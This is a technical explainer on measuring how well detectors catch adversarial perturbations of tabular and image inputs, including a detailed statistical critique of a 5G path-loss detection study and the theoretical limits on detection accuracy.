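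A high AUC doesn't guarantee a good threshold. When Kaul and colleagues used their own detector to protect LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text, one test gave an AUC of 0.99 but an accuracy of only 89.5%. If J is the largest gap between recall and false alarm rate at any threshold, the ROC curve lies on or below the line recall = false alarm rate + J, so the AUC can't exceed 1 − (1 − J)²/2. An AUC of 0.99 therefore requires a J of at least 0.86, so on a balanced test set some threshold would have given at least 93% accuracy. Assuming that the set was balanced, the detector ranked the images very well but used a
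 poorly chosen threshold.

The same kind of reasoning can expose errors. If an ROC curve reaches 91% recall at a false alarm rate of 13%, recall is at least 91% at every higher false alarm rate, so the area under the curve (AUC) is at least 0.91 × 0.87, or 0.79. Kaul and colleagues report roughly these error rates for the Mahalanobis detector against the Square attack, but another table gives an AUC of 0.55 for the same detector, attack, dataset and classifier. Both figures can't describe the same scores on the same images, and it is hard to tell which is correct without the underlying counts and scores.

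### Recall at a fixed false alarm rate

A comparison is closer to actual use when every detector is set to the same low false alarm rate and scored by the share of attacks it catches. Fraud researchers often work this way. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* that fraud systems usually operate at a low false alarm rate to keep the number of alerts manageable. Their baseline classifier, which looks for card fraud rather than perturbations, caught 58% of fraudulent transactions at a false alarm rate of 1%. Fraud made up 1.2% of the online transactions in their data, so about 41% of the classifier's alerts would be genuine. They also report a partial AUC of 0.42, which covers only false alarm rates up to 1%. If they normalised it by dividing the area by the width of that range, it is the classifier's average recall there.

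Kaul and colleagues did not hold the false alarm rate fixed across baselines in their perturbed-image comparison. They set the rate on training data to 15% for the Mahalanobis detector and 20% for feature squeezing. Part of feature squeezing's advantage in recall against Square may come from its larger allowance for false alarms.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* sets each detector's threshold at the 98th percentile of its scores on 100 held-out clean images. According to the paper, this ensures that each detector flags at most 2% of clean inputs.

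In the published results, false alarm rates can be well above the 2% target. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, the false alarm rate is recall × (1 − precision)/precision. One baseline had a recall of 100% and a precision of 93.4% on the same image collection used to set its threshold, or 7 false alarms per 100 clean images. The study's own best detector, when moved from medical to everyday images, had a recall of 99% and a precision of 86% against one attack, or 16 false alarms per 100. The baseline that flagged every image also had a 2% target. The researchers explain such cases by saying that clean images from the new collection can score higher than those used to set the threshold.

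Even without such a shift, 100 clean records are too few to reliably set a threshold for a 2% false alarm rate. If two of the 100 lie above the threshold, there is roughly a 12% chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 5%, which is the probability that a 5% rate would put at most two of 100 records above the threshold. A target of 0.1% would need at least several thousand clean records. Recall at a fixed target is therefore meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate that the detector reached on separate test records.

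### Which records enter the count

Researchers also have to decide which records to include. Eniser and colleagues removed clean images that the classifier got wrong and perturbed images that it still got right. Their attack recall therefore covers only successful attacks, and their false alarm rate leaves out the misclassified clean images, which might well be the ones a detector is most likely to flag.

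A study of a regressor must choose an error tolerance before it can use this rule. If it instead counts every altered record as an attack, its recall includes perturbations that did little harm. The agent study shows how much this choice might matter. The detector meant to catch 80% of successful attacks flagged only 22% of failed ones, which that study counted as negatives. Counting them as attacks would have lowered the detector's recall.

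### How large a difference has to be

An attack recall or false alarm rate p measured on n records has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of perturbed records for recall and the number of clean records for the false alarm rate. For a rate of 90% on 500 records, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about ±2.6 points. With 100 perturbed images, as in the firewall tests, the margin around 90% is almost ±6 points. The formula assumes independent records, so the real uncertainty is larger when the sample contains near-identical neighbours or overlapping time windows.

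The formula fails when a detector makes no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. A better rule is that a detector with no false alarms on n clean records could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3/n. Eniser and colleagues' detector raised none on 3,588 clean images in their FGSM test on CIFAR-10, so its true rate could still be 0.08%. If 0.1% of inputs were attacks, nearly half of its alerts would then be false, even if it caught every attack.

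Many papers report a standard deviation over repeated runs instead. Eniser and colleagues ran each experiment eight times with different random seeds and different neurons. The standard deviation measures how much the result depends on randomness in training, which can be considerable. Kaul and colleagues' detector, for example, had a recall of 73% on blurred images with a standard deviation of 10 points. But if every run uses the same test images, the standard deviation does not include the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

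For two detectors tested on the same records, McNemar's test is more sensitive than comparing their separate margins of error. It uses only the records that one detector gets right and the other gets wrong. If b is the number that only the first gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the detectors label 450 and 460 of 500 records correctly, for accuracies of 90% and 92%. If they disagree on 14 records, split 2 to 12, the statistic is 100/14, or 7.1, which is good evidence that the second is better. If they disagree on 50, split 20 to 30, the statistic is 100/50, or 2, which is not significant. Running the test separately on perturbed and clean records makes sense, because a test on overall accuracy would again mix missed attacks with false alarms.

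Comparisons across many attacks or datasets call for a different method. The Friedman test ranks the detectors within each condition, with 1 for the best, and averages the ranks. For k detectors, N conditions and average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the statistic is

12N/(k(k + 1)) × (R₁² + … + Rₖ² − k(k + 1)²/4)

Kaul and colleagues' main accuracy results compare five detectors on 13 attacks, and their own detector ranks first on every attack. The Mahalanobis detector and feature squeezing tie with an average rank of 2.62, and the other two average 4.15 and 4.62. A Friedman test on these ranks gives a statistic of 42.8, above the 5% cut-off of 9.5, so the five detectors are clearly not equally accurate.

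The Nemenyi test is then used to find which pairs differ. Two average ranks must be at least q·√(k(k + 1)/(6N)) apart, where q is about 2.73 for five detectors at the 5% level. Here the required distance is 1.69, and the winner leads the next two by 1.62, so its lead is not significant, even though it won on all 13 attacks by at least 6.5 percentage points. Ranks discard the size of each win, and the test is strict because it corrects for all ten possible pairs. In a simple sign test against one competitor chosen in advance, the probability of 13 wins out of 13 by luck would be about 1 in 4,000. Both tests also treat the attacks as independent, which they aren't, because AutoAttack, one of the 13, includes Square and versions of Auto-PGD, which are also counted separately.

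### The least a comparison should report

A comparison should report each detector's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, separately for each attack and perturbation size. Readers can then calculate the threshold-based scores, including precision for the share of inputs they expect to be attacked. The comparison should also state where the clean records came from and whether the perturbed records include some that had little effect on the regressor's output.

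Researchers should compare detectors at the same target false alarm rate, such as 1%, with thresholds set on clean records that appear in neither training nor testing. They should report each detector's attack recall and the false alarm rate it actually reached, both with margins of error. They can include the AUC with these figures but not in place of them. Any claim that one detector is better than another requires a paired test on the same records, and any F1 score should appear beside the F1 score of a detector that flags every record.

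## How well did classifiers detect attacks on a model of radio signal loss?

Legashev and colleagues trained a regressor to predict radio signal loss, attacked its inputs, ran three detectors on the result, and measured the regressor's error again after removing the records that the best detector, LightGBM, flagged. LightGBM scored about 98% on every metric they reported. The paper gives no false alarm rate, but its scores are detailed enough to work out approximate error rates. The size of the perturbation suggests that many perturbed records contained values that no real measurement could have. If so, a very simple rule might have caught them.

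### The simulated network

The data came from an emulator that *DeepMIMO* (Alkhateeb, 2019) describes. It builds on a ray-tracing program, which sends hundreds of rays from a base station into a three-dimensional model of a street, follows their reflections, and keeps up to 25 of the strongest paths to each user. For each path, the program returns the received power, phase, delay, and the angles at which the signal leaves the base station and arrives at the user. The same scenario and settings always give the same dataset, so the records lack the random noise of real measurements.

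Legashev and colleagues chose a scenario modelled on the centre of Boston. One base station stands 15 metres above the street and transmits at 28 GHz to a grid of 965,090 user positions, 2 metres above the ground. Buildings block the signal to most of these positions. The final dataset has 105,842 records, or 11% of the grid. In 40,387 records the user has a direct line of sight to the base station, and in the other 65,455 the user receives only reflected signals.

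Each record holds twelve quantities:

- the user's x and y coordinates and distance from the base station, in metres
- path loss, the weakening of the signal on its way to the user, in decibels
- two angles of departure, two angles of arrival and the phase, in degrees
- received power, in watts
- time of arrival, in seconds
- line-of-sight status, coded 1 for a direct path, 0 for reflected paths only and −1 for no path at all

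The code −1 never occurs in the final dataset, because the two groups above account for every record.

A linear regressor predicted path loss from the other features, with an MSE of 38.51 and an R² of 0.8 on clean records. Its typical error was therefore about 6.2 decibels, or a factor of four in signal power.

That is a poor result for this task, because received power is one of the inputs. Path loss is a logarithm of the ratio of power sent to power received. If a base station sends 1 watt, the loss is 100 decibels when 10^-10 watts arrive and 110 when 10^-11 watts arrive. Anyone who knew the power sent could calculate the loss almost directly, with some error if the power feature covers only one of several paths. A linear regressor can't take a logarithm, so it has to multiply the received power in watts by a fixed weight, and that weight matters a great deal for the attack.

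### A push in one direction

An attacker who makes path loss look higher than it is could cause the network to drop users with good connections. Legashev and colleagues therefore used a version of FGSM that always raises the predicted path loss. Ordinary FGSM pushes predictions further from the true value, raising those that are already too high and lowering those that are too low.

The researchers tried four perturbation sizes, which the paper prints as 1^-10, 1^-9, 1^-8 and 1^-7. These all equal 1, so they almost certainly stand for 10^-10 to 10^-7. The printed attack formula also mistakenly leaves out the clean record and gives the perturbed record as ε times the sign of the gradient. If the researchers had used this formula, every value in the perturbed records would have been nearly zero, and the R² could not have stayed near its reported value.

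They also varied the attack share from 0.2 to 0.99999. The results for the regressor are for an ε of 10^-10 and a share of 0.99999, which means practically every record:

| | MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records | 38.51 | 0.80 |
| After the attack | 51.40 | 0.72 |
| After removing flagged records | 37.55 | 0.80 |

The attack raised the MSE by 33%, and the typical miss from 6.2 to 7.2 decibels.

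The paper does not report how far the predictions moved, but the rise in MSE gives a good estimate. In a linear regressor, this attack adds the same amount d to every prediction. If the clean errors average zero, as they should in a least-squares fit, the MSE rises by d². It rose by 12.89, so d is about 3.6 decibels.

Raising every prediction by 3.6 decibels brings a prediction closer to the true value if it was originally more than 1.8 decibels too low. If the errors were normally distributed, this would apply to about 39% of the records. The detectors still had to flag these records as attacked.

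Legashev and colleagues found that this one-directional version did the most damage, and that the changes in other configurations were insignificant. Neither finding fits well with the mathematics of a linear regressor. Ordinary FGSM with the same ε should do more harm, because it never reduces an error. If the errors were normally distributed, an FGSM shift of 3.6 decibels would have raised the MSE to about 87. The damage should also grow with the square of ε, so an ε of 10^-9 should already have pushed the MSE above 1,300, but they report the sharp rise at 10^-7. It is therefore somewhat unclear which perturbation produced which result.

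### From averages to error rates

For the comparison of detectors, the attack share was 0.6 and ε was again 10^-10:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9835 | 0.9833 | 0.9834 |
| XGBoost | 0.9828 | 0.9816 | 0.9822 |
| CatBoost | 0.9777 | 0.9646 | 0.9703 |

The abstract by Legashev and colleagues sums this up as 98% accuracy for LightGBM. The paper does not say whether the scores describe the perturbed class alone or an average over both classes, but CatBoost's scores suggest an average. For a single class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The harmonic mean of CatBoost's 0.9777 and 0.9646 is 0.9711, but the paper gives an F1 of 0.9703. That gap is too large to come from rounding, but a macro F1 can differ from the harmonic mean of macro precision and recall because it averages the F1 scores of the two classes.

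If the scores are macro averages and CatBoost flagged every perturbed record, its macro recall of 0.9646 means that it also flagged 7.1% of the clean ones. In a test set of 600 perturbed and 400 clean records, that would be about 28 false alarms. Precision would then be 600/628, or 95.5%, for the perturbed class and 100% for the clean class, which averages 0.977, and the macro F1 would be 0.970. All three macro values are within 0.0003 of the published ones, and the match would be even closer if 60.3% of the records were perturbed.

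The same calculation works for the other two detectors. The rates below are reconstructed by assuming macro averaging and about 60% perturbed records, and do not appear in the paper.

| | Attack recall | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 98.7% | 2.1% | 98.4% |
| XGBoost | 98.8% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| CatBoost | nearly 100% | about 7% | 97.2% |

Legashev and colleagues write that they balanced the perturbed and normal data for training the classifiers. The reconstruction would fail if the test set also had equal numbers of each, but such a test set can't produce these scores. With equal classes and a macro recall of 0.9646, macro precision can be at most 0.967, and CatBoost's was 0.978. XGBoost's scores are also impossible with equal classes, though by a smaller margin. An average weighted by class size, the other common option, doesn't fit the scores either, because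 at a 60% share it would cap CatBoost's precision at about 0.968.

Swapping the two classes leaves macro averages unchanged, so they also fit a solution in which about 60% of the test records were clean. In that case, LightGBM would have caught 97.9% of attacks with 1.3% false alarms, XGBoost 97.5% with 1.2%, and CatBoost 93% with almost no false alarms. The first solution is more natural because the paper defines the 0.6 as the fraction of attacked data.

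CatBoost's F1 could also be a misprint, in which case the scores could describe the perturbed class alone. If that class made up 60% of the inputs, LightGBM would have had a recall of 98.3% and a false alarm rate of 2.5%, and CatBoost a recall of 96.5% and a false alarm rate of 3.3%. But the misprinted value would then have to match, by chance, almost exactly the one that macro averaging gives.

### Which detector was best?

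LightGBM has the highest score in every column of the published table, so Legashev and colleagues chose it. In the reconstruction, it has the fewest false alarms but misses the most attacks. Out of 1,000 perturbed records, LightGBM misses about 13, XGBoost about 12 and CatBoost at most one. Out of 1,000 clean records, LightGBM wrongly flags about 21, XGBoost about 25 and CatBoost about 70.

The choice between CatBoost and LightGBM therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When perturbed and clean records are equally common, CatBoost is the better choice if a missed attack is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm. When only 1% of records are perturbed, a missed attack would have to be nearly 400 times as harmful. At that rate, about a third of LightGBM's alerts would be genuine, compared with one in eight of CatBoost's. In the mirror solution the roles reverse,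 and CatBoost suits an operator who can't tolerate false alarms.

CatBoost's high recall and high false alarm rate may partly reflect its threshold. With a higher threshold, it might perform as well as LightGBM and XGBoost. An ROC curve or a comparison at a fixed false alarm rate would show whether it does, but the paper has neither. It also has no repeated runs or paired test, so the tiny gap between LightGBM and XGBoost is not a good reason to prefer either.

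All three detectors' error rates could also be quite different on a new street if neighbouring or twin samples were split between the training and test sets.

### The 5,029 remaining records

Legashev and colleagues removed the test records that LightGBM flagged, which left 5,029. The regressor's MSE on these was 37.55. They conclude that isolating the flagged records restores the regressor's original performance.

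The number 5,029 does not fit the attack share of 0.99999 printed above the results. A fifth of the dataset is about 21,000 records. At that share, all of them would be expected to be perturbed, and a detector that misses 1.3% of attacks would leave only about 270. The regressor's MSE on those would be close to 51, not 38.

If 60% of the records were perturbed, LightGBM's reconstructed error rates imply that about 40% would remain after filtering. Since 5,029 remained, the full set would have had roughly 12,600 records, a figure the paper doesn't give. That is close to 30% of the 42,337 records set aside for the attack, so the researchers may have trained the detector on 70% of that sample and tested it on the rest, though this is a guess. LightGBM would have rejected around 100 of the roughly 5,030 clean records and let through around 100 perturbed ones.

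The drop in MSE from 38.51 to 37.55 doesn't show that the regressor became better than it was before the attack. If errors are normally distributed, an MSE of this size measured on 5,029 records has a standard error of about 0.8, so a difference of about 1 could easily be chance. The 37.55 also covers only the records the system kept, so it doesn't measure the effect on users whose records the system rejected.

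### How one ten-billionth could move the prediction

An ε of 10^-10 is tiny for most of these features. It changes a user's distance from the base station by about the width of an atom, yet the attack shifted the prediction by about 3.6 decibels.

In a linear regressor, the attack shifts the prediction by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A shift of 3.6 with an ε of 10^-10 therefore requires absolute weights that add up to 3.6 × 10^10. If the features had been standardised to a standard deviation of 1, the absolute weights would probably have added up to a few tens of decibels, and the attack would have moved the prediction by a few billionths of a decibel. The regressor must have used at least one feature in units that make its values tiny. This holds even if ε was a thousand times larger than the paper suggests, since the absolute weights would still add up to 36 million.

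Only two features have very small values. One is time of arrival, which is a few ten-millionths of a second for a user 100 metres away. No sensible fit would give this feature a weight of 3.6 × 10^10, because the prediction would then change by 36 decibels for every nanosecond, or every 30 centimetres of signal path.

The other is received power in watts. In a ray-tracing example that MathWorks publishes for a small cell at 28 GHz, path losses are about 104 to 112 decibels, so a 1-watt signal arrives as roughly 4 × 10^-11 to 6 × 10^-12 watts. Least squares gives very large weights to features this small. For example, if path loss has a standard deviation of 14 decibels (about what the reported MSE and R² imply), received power has a standard deviation of 10^-10 watts, and their correlation is −0.3, a regression on power alone has a weight of −0.3 × 14/10^-10, or −4.2 × 10^10. The paper does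 not list the weights or the base station's transmit power, so this only checks that the order of magnitude is reasonable.

A perturbation of 10^-10 watts is large for received power, at between 2 and 18 times the entire signal in the MathWorks example. Legashev and colleagues report a strong inverse relationship between power and path loss, so the weight on power is probably negative, and an attack that raises the prediction has to lower the power. But subtracting 10^-10 from 4 × 10^-11 leaves −6 × 10^-11 watts, which is impossible because received power can't be negative.

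Line-of-sight status is also inversely related to path loss, so the attack would probably turn a clean 0 into −0.0000000001, which is not one of the three permitted codes.

### Language models and the minus sign

A companion study from Orenburg, *Investigating cybersecurity incidents using large language models in latest-generation wireless networks* (2025), provides some evidence that this is what happened. It compares six language models on the same kind of task. The researchers fine-tuned the models (continued the training of existing models) on 41,837 clean and perturbed records and tested them on 500, with equal numbers from each class. Together, these 42,337 records equal exactly 40% of the simulated dataset, so they were probably the ones that the first study had set aside for its attack.

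The best language model reached an F1 of 0.89, well below the boosted trees. The researchers note that ensemble classifiers are more accurate, but they were also interested in whether a language model could explain its decisions in words, which boosted trees don't do. In some explanations, the model flagged received power and line-of-sight values of "-0.00" as suspicious.

A computer prints "-0.00" when it rounds a very small negative number to two decimal places. Zero and a received power of 10^-11 watts both appear as "0.00". If the models received records rounded this way, the rounding would have removed a perturbation of 10^-10 from almost every feature, leaving the minus sign as the only visible trace of the attack.

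A language model's explanation does not necessarily describe how it reached its answer, and the models may also have used other patterns. But the two features in the explanations are the ones for which the arithmetic predicts negative values close to zero, so the perturbed records probably did contain such values.

One language model's scores would also fit a detector that relies on such a trace. Its precision was 0.90, and its recall and F1 were both 0.87. If these are macro averages, the recalls for the two classes add up to 1.74. With classes of equal size, a recall of 0.87 for each would give a precision of only 0.87. For precision to round to 0.90, the recalls must be almost as far apart as possible, near 1.00 for one class and 0.74 for the other. With 250 test records in each class, the model would have misclassified about 65 records in one class and almost none in the other.

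The scores would be the same whether the weaker class was the perturbed one or the clean one. If it was the perturbed one, the model missed a quarter of the attacks and raised almost no false alarms. A detector that flagged every record with a misplaced minus sign would do the same if some perturbed records had none. If the weaker class was the clean one, the model caught nearly every attack but rejected a quarter of the clean records, and misplaced minus signs would not explain this result.

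The test set is also too small to rank the better models. For example, this model's F1 is 0.02 below the best model's, a difference of about 10 records out of 500. That difference would be significant by McNemar's test only if the two models classified at most about 26 records differently.

### Would a simple validity check do as well?

If the attack left impossible values behind, an operator might not need a trained detector. Three rules would cover the features in question:

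- Received power must not be negative.
- Line-of-sight status must be exactly −1, 0 or 1.
- For a user with a direct path, the arrival time multiplied by the speed of light must equal the distance.

The third rule works because an ε of 10^-10 seconds corresponds to 3 centimetres of travel, while the distance feature hardly changes. In simulated data, the distance implied by the timing should match the distance feature much more closely than that. In a real network, ordinary timing errors would probably correspond to more than 3 centimetres, so the rule would be of little use there.

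None of the three checks should raise false alarms on clean simulated records, except through rounding errors in the third. LightGBM appears to have flagged about 2% of those records. But neither study reports such a check, so whether one would match the boosted trees is untested.

The number of attacks the rules would catch depends partly on numerical precision. The researchers ran the attack in PyTorch, a software library that keeps about seven significant digits by default. At that precision, 0 − 10^-10 remains a small negative number, but 1 − 10^-10 rounds back to 1. The rule for line-of-sight status would then catch perturbed records only for users without a direct path, who make up 62% of the dataset. The rules would still catch many of the others, because their power would be negative. But if the base station sends 1 watt, users with a direct path and within about 85 metres receive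 more than 10^-10 watts, so their power would remain positive after the attack. The rule for arrival times might still catch these records.

This could explain why the boosted trees made any mistakes. A tree can separate 0 from −10^-10 with a single test, so LightGBM should have come close to 100% if every perturbed record contained an impossible value. Its errors may be concentrated among nearby users with a direct path, whose perturbed records look normal. Counting the errors separately for the two groups of users would test this.

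The published script *data utils*, built on the DeepMIMO generator, stores line-of-sight status as an integer, so it would convert a perturbed value of −10^-10 to 0 and erase the perturbation. The script also takes the square root of received power, which produces an error value if the power is negative. An attack on a table of features can therefore be impossible against a system that processes the same quantities in its own format.

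An attacker who knew the rules could easily obey them by leaving line-of-sight status alone and never lowering power below zero, but this would weaken the attack. If nearly all of the regressor's sensitivity comes from the weight on power, reducing a user's power to zero raises the prediction by that weight times the power received. At the signal levels in the MathWorks example, that increase is 0.2 to 1.6 decibels instead of 3.6. To cause a larger error, the attacker would have to change other features, such as distance or the angles, by far more than 10^-10.

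## What makes a perturbation easy or hard to detect?

The boosted trees in the 5G study labelled about 98% of records correctly, probably in part because the perturbation produced values that no real measurement could have. Perturbations that don't produce such values can be much harder to detect, and for some of them no classifier would do much better than guessing. The best achievable accuracy depends on how much the distributions of perturbed and clean records overlap, which in turn depends on ε, the direction of the perturbation, the relationships between features and measurement noise.

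### The limit on any detector

Suppose a sensor reports whole numbers from 1 to 4, and an attacker adds 1 to every reading. The two kinds of record then have these distributions:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Perturbed | 0% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

If clean and attacked records are equally common, a detector that uses a single reading is most accurate when it assigns each reading to the kind of record that produces it more often. It therefore passes a reading of 1 and flags all others. This catches every attack but also flags 60% of the clean records, so the accuracy is (100% + 40%)/2 = 70%.

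The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, take every reading that is more common among clean records and add up the differences in frequency. Here only the reading 1 qualifies, so TV is 0.4. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With equal classes, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + TV)/2

The formula holds because accuracy on classes of equal size is (1 + attack recall − false alarm rate)/2, and TV is the largest gap between recall and false alarm rate that any detector can achieve. When TV is 0.4, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can therefore catch at most 41% of attacks, and it often catches far fewer. In the sensor example, it could flag all the 5s and a tenth of the 4s, which would catch 12% of attacks.

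The limit applies to anything a detector computes from the record, so summary features and the regressor's activations can't raise it, although they can help a classifier get closer to it when training data is limited. For the 5G data, LightGBM's reconstructed error rates (98.7% recall and 2.1% false alarms) are possible only if the TV is at least 0.97, so the clean and perturbed records hardly overlapped.

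### Shifts along and against a correlation

There is an exact formula for the limit when the features follow a normal distribution and the attack adds the same shift to every record. Let s be the list of signs, +1 or −1, that FGSM assigns to the features, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which holds the features' variances and covariances. Then

d = ε·√(sᵀΣ⁻¹s) and best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The best detector computes a weighted sum of the features, and d is the number of standard deviations by which the attack moves that sum. With the threshold halfway between the clean and perturbed averages, a share Φ(d/2) of each class falls on the correct side.

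Suppose two features, such as readings from side-by-side thermometers, each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. If ε is 0.1 and a linear regressor has weights (1, −1), an attack that raises the prediction adds 0.1 to the first reading and subtracts 0.1 from the second, which shifts the difference between them by 0.2. This difference normally has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, or a standard deviation of 0.14, so d is 1.41 and the best possible accuracy is about 76%.

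If the regressor has weights (1, 1), the attack raises both readings. It moves their sum by 0.2, but the sum has a standard deviation of about 2, so d is only 0.10 and the best possible accuracy is about 52%. The prediction changes by 0.2 for both regressors. A detector that used only one thermometer would be limited to 52% in either case, because detecting the first attack more accurately requires the difference between the two readings.

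These figures assume that the attack always pushes the prediction in the same direction, as the 5G attack did. Under ordinary FGSM, if upward and downward pushes are equally likely and the direction can't be inferred from the record, the limits fall from 76% to 68% and from 52% to 50.1%.

Even 76% accuracy would be of little use when attacks are rare. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector facing a one-directional attack with a d of 1.41 catches at most 18% of the perturbed records. Catching 90% would require a d of about 3.6. Detection is easier when many records can be examined together. If 50 independent records each have the second attack's d of 0.10, their combined d is 0.10 × √50 = 0.71, which raises the accuracy limit from 52% to 64%. But this only tells the operator whether the whole batch is perturbed.

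### The same harm with different detectability

The two thermometer attacks are arguably not equally harmful. A change of 0.2 is large for the first regressor, whose clean predictions have a standard deviation of 0.14, but small for the second, where the standard deviation is about 2. On this view, detectability is just harm measured relative to the usual spread of predictions.

This is partly true for linear regressors. If an attack moves the prediction by k standard deviations of the clean predictions, d is at least k, because a detector could flag unusual predictions. But d can be much larger than k.

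Two attacks can do the same harm but differ in how easy they are to detect. Suppose one regressor has weights (1, 0.01) and another has (1, −0.01). Their predictions are nearly the same for a typical clean record and have a standard deviation of about 1. With an ε of 0.1, the attack moves each prediction by 0.101, so the harm is the same on either scale. However, the attack raises both features for the first regressor and moves them in opposite directions for the second. The best possible detection accuracy is again 52% for the first and 76% for the second.

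An attacker who knows the correlation can exploit this by raising both features by about 0.102, which is enough to move the second regressor's prediction by 0.101. The largest change to a feature is almost the same as before, but the limit on detection falls from 76% to 52%.

The 5G attack shifted predictions by about 3.6 decibels. Judging by the reported MSE and R², the clean predictions had a standard deviation of roughly 12.4 decibels, so k, the shift in standard deviations, was about 0.29. If the predictions were normally distributed, a detector using only the predictions could reach only about 56% accuracy. The boosted trees must have relied mostly on other information in the records.

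### Larger perturbations

In the thermometer example, both the harm and the detector's best possible accuracy grow with ε. The rise in MSE below is for a regressor whose errors on unperturbed inputs average zero.

| ε | Change in prediction | Rise in MSE | Best accuracy, weights (1, −1) | Best accuracy, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 64% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 76% | 52% |
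| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 92% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 99.8% | 58% |

MSE increases with the square of ε, without limit, while detection accuracy levels off near 100%. A detector could not reach 76% accuracy on the second attack until ε was about 1.4, which would change the prediction by 2.8.

If a study tests several values of ε, the detector's F1 and the regressor's error may rise together simply because both depend on ε. That correlation doesn't mean the detector can identify the most harmful records at a given ε.

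A smaller perturbation can be easier to detect than a larger one, though. If the attacker on the whole-number sensor adds 0.1 instead of 1, the readings become 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1. None of these occurs in clean data, so TV rises from 0.4 to 1 and a detector can catch every attack with no false alarms.

### Values and relationships that clean records never break

Real tabular data has many such restrictions. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish several kinds in their review of attacks on tabular data. Some features can't change, such as a date of birth. Others have a fixed type or range. For example, an age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120, and a yes-or-no feature has to be 0 or 1. Features can also depend on one another, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt.

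FGSM will almost certainly break a sum like this. If the gradient is nonzero for all three debts, each debt moves up or down by ε. The total then changes by ε and the sum of the two parts by zero or 2ε, which leaves a mismatch of ε or 3ε. In clean data the difference between the total and the sum of its parts has zero variance, so even a tiny ε separates perturbed inputs from clean ones perfectly, unless the system rounds the change away.

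An attacker can repair a perturbed record by rounding values, leaving fixed features alone and recalculating totals, but this often weakens the attack. For example, rounding erases a change of 0.1 to a whole-number feature, so the attacker must either move the feature by a full unit or leave it unchanged.

Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 considered in some way whether their perturbed records were feasible. Thirty-eight considered the types and ranges of features, 33 considered unchangeable features and 28 considered dependencies between features, but only 13 considered all three. Nearly all the attacks target classifiers, but these restrictions concern the data, so they apply equally to a regressor's inputs. A detector trained on an attack that ignores them may learn to recognise little more than invalid records.

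Records generated by a model trained on real ones aren't necessarily valid either. The review cites one finding that up to 99% of the records from such generators broke feasibility rules.

Defenders can also add restrictions. The review describes a defence that creates new yes-or-no features by combining existing ones with an exclusive-or operation, which returns 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds. Clean records satisfy the added relationships automatically, but an attacker will probably break some of them unless they know about the relationships and recalculate the new features.

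### Feature scales and the tabular benchmark

FGSM moves every feature by the same ε, so the features' units affect how easy the perturbation is to detect. For independent features, d² is the sum of (ε/σ)² over all features, where σ is each feature's standard deviation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 0.3 and another 0.01, an ε of 0.01 moves the first by a thirtieth of its standard deviation and the second by a full standard deviation. The best possible detector then has an accuracy of 69%, almost entirely because of the second feature.

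*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the change in each numerical feature by that feature's standard deviation and adding up the results. With the common practice of rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, even a small ε can move a record far outside the ordinary values, because one extreme value can stretch the range so much that the ordinary values occupy a tiny part of it.

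*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test, with five attacks on four types of classifier and eleven datasets. It counted a perturbed record as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance, which for a fixed shift is the same as d, exceeded a statistical cut-off. Three of the attacks, FGSM and its iterative variants BIM and PGD, limit the change to each feature. The other two, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, search for a small overall change that alters the classifier's label.

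| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | at or near 100% | 14–34% | 20–46% |
| COMPAS (criminal justice records) | 100% | 6–9% | 22–51% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |

The range for each attack covers the four classifiers. DeepFool often fooled the classifiers while changing the records relatively little, so with attacks on classifiers, too, an effective attack is not necessarily easy to detect. This result does not apply directly to regressors, because DeepFool works by pushing an input across a boundary between classes, which regressors do not have.

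The benchmark computes its outlier rates by comparing each perturbed record with its own clean original, which a detector never has, so the rates are not attack recalls. The paper also gives no outlier rate for clean records, so there is no false alarm rate to compare them with.

The perturbations were also large. For FGSM, He and colleagues give a standard ε of 0.3, or 30% of a feature's range, but this does not fit all their results. On the Higgs dataset, moving at least 80% of the 28 features by 0.3 would put the perturbed record a straight-line distance of at least 1.4 from the clean one, but the largest distance they report is 0.25. The ε of 0.07 that they list elsewhere for this dataset fits this distance better.

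The dataset can matter as much as the attack. BIM produced only 11% outliers against one classifier on phoneme, a dataset with five features. On the Breast Cancer dataset, even Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool produced 67–93% outliers. He et al. suggest that the clean records there are tightly clustered. Correlation between features may also contribute. The features include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which nearly determine one another, so an attack that raises the radius and lowers the perimeter could be easier to detect.

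### Perturbations that preserve distributions and correlations

An attacker can try to leave the usual statistics intact. The particle-physics study *Shapes are not enough* introduces such an attack on classifiers of collision events. For each feature of an event, the attack uses the sign of the gradient to choose a direction and generates several possible changes. It then picks the one that least disturbs the feature's distribution and the correlations between features across the dataset.

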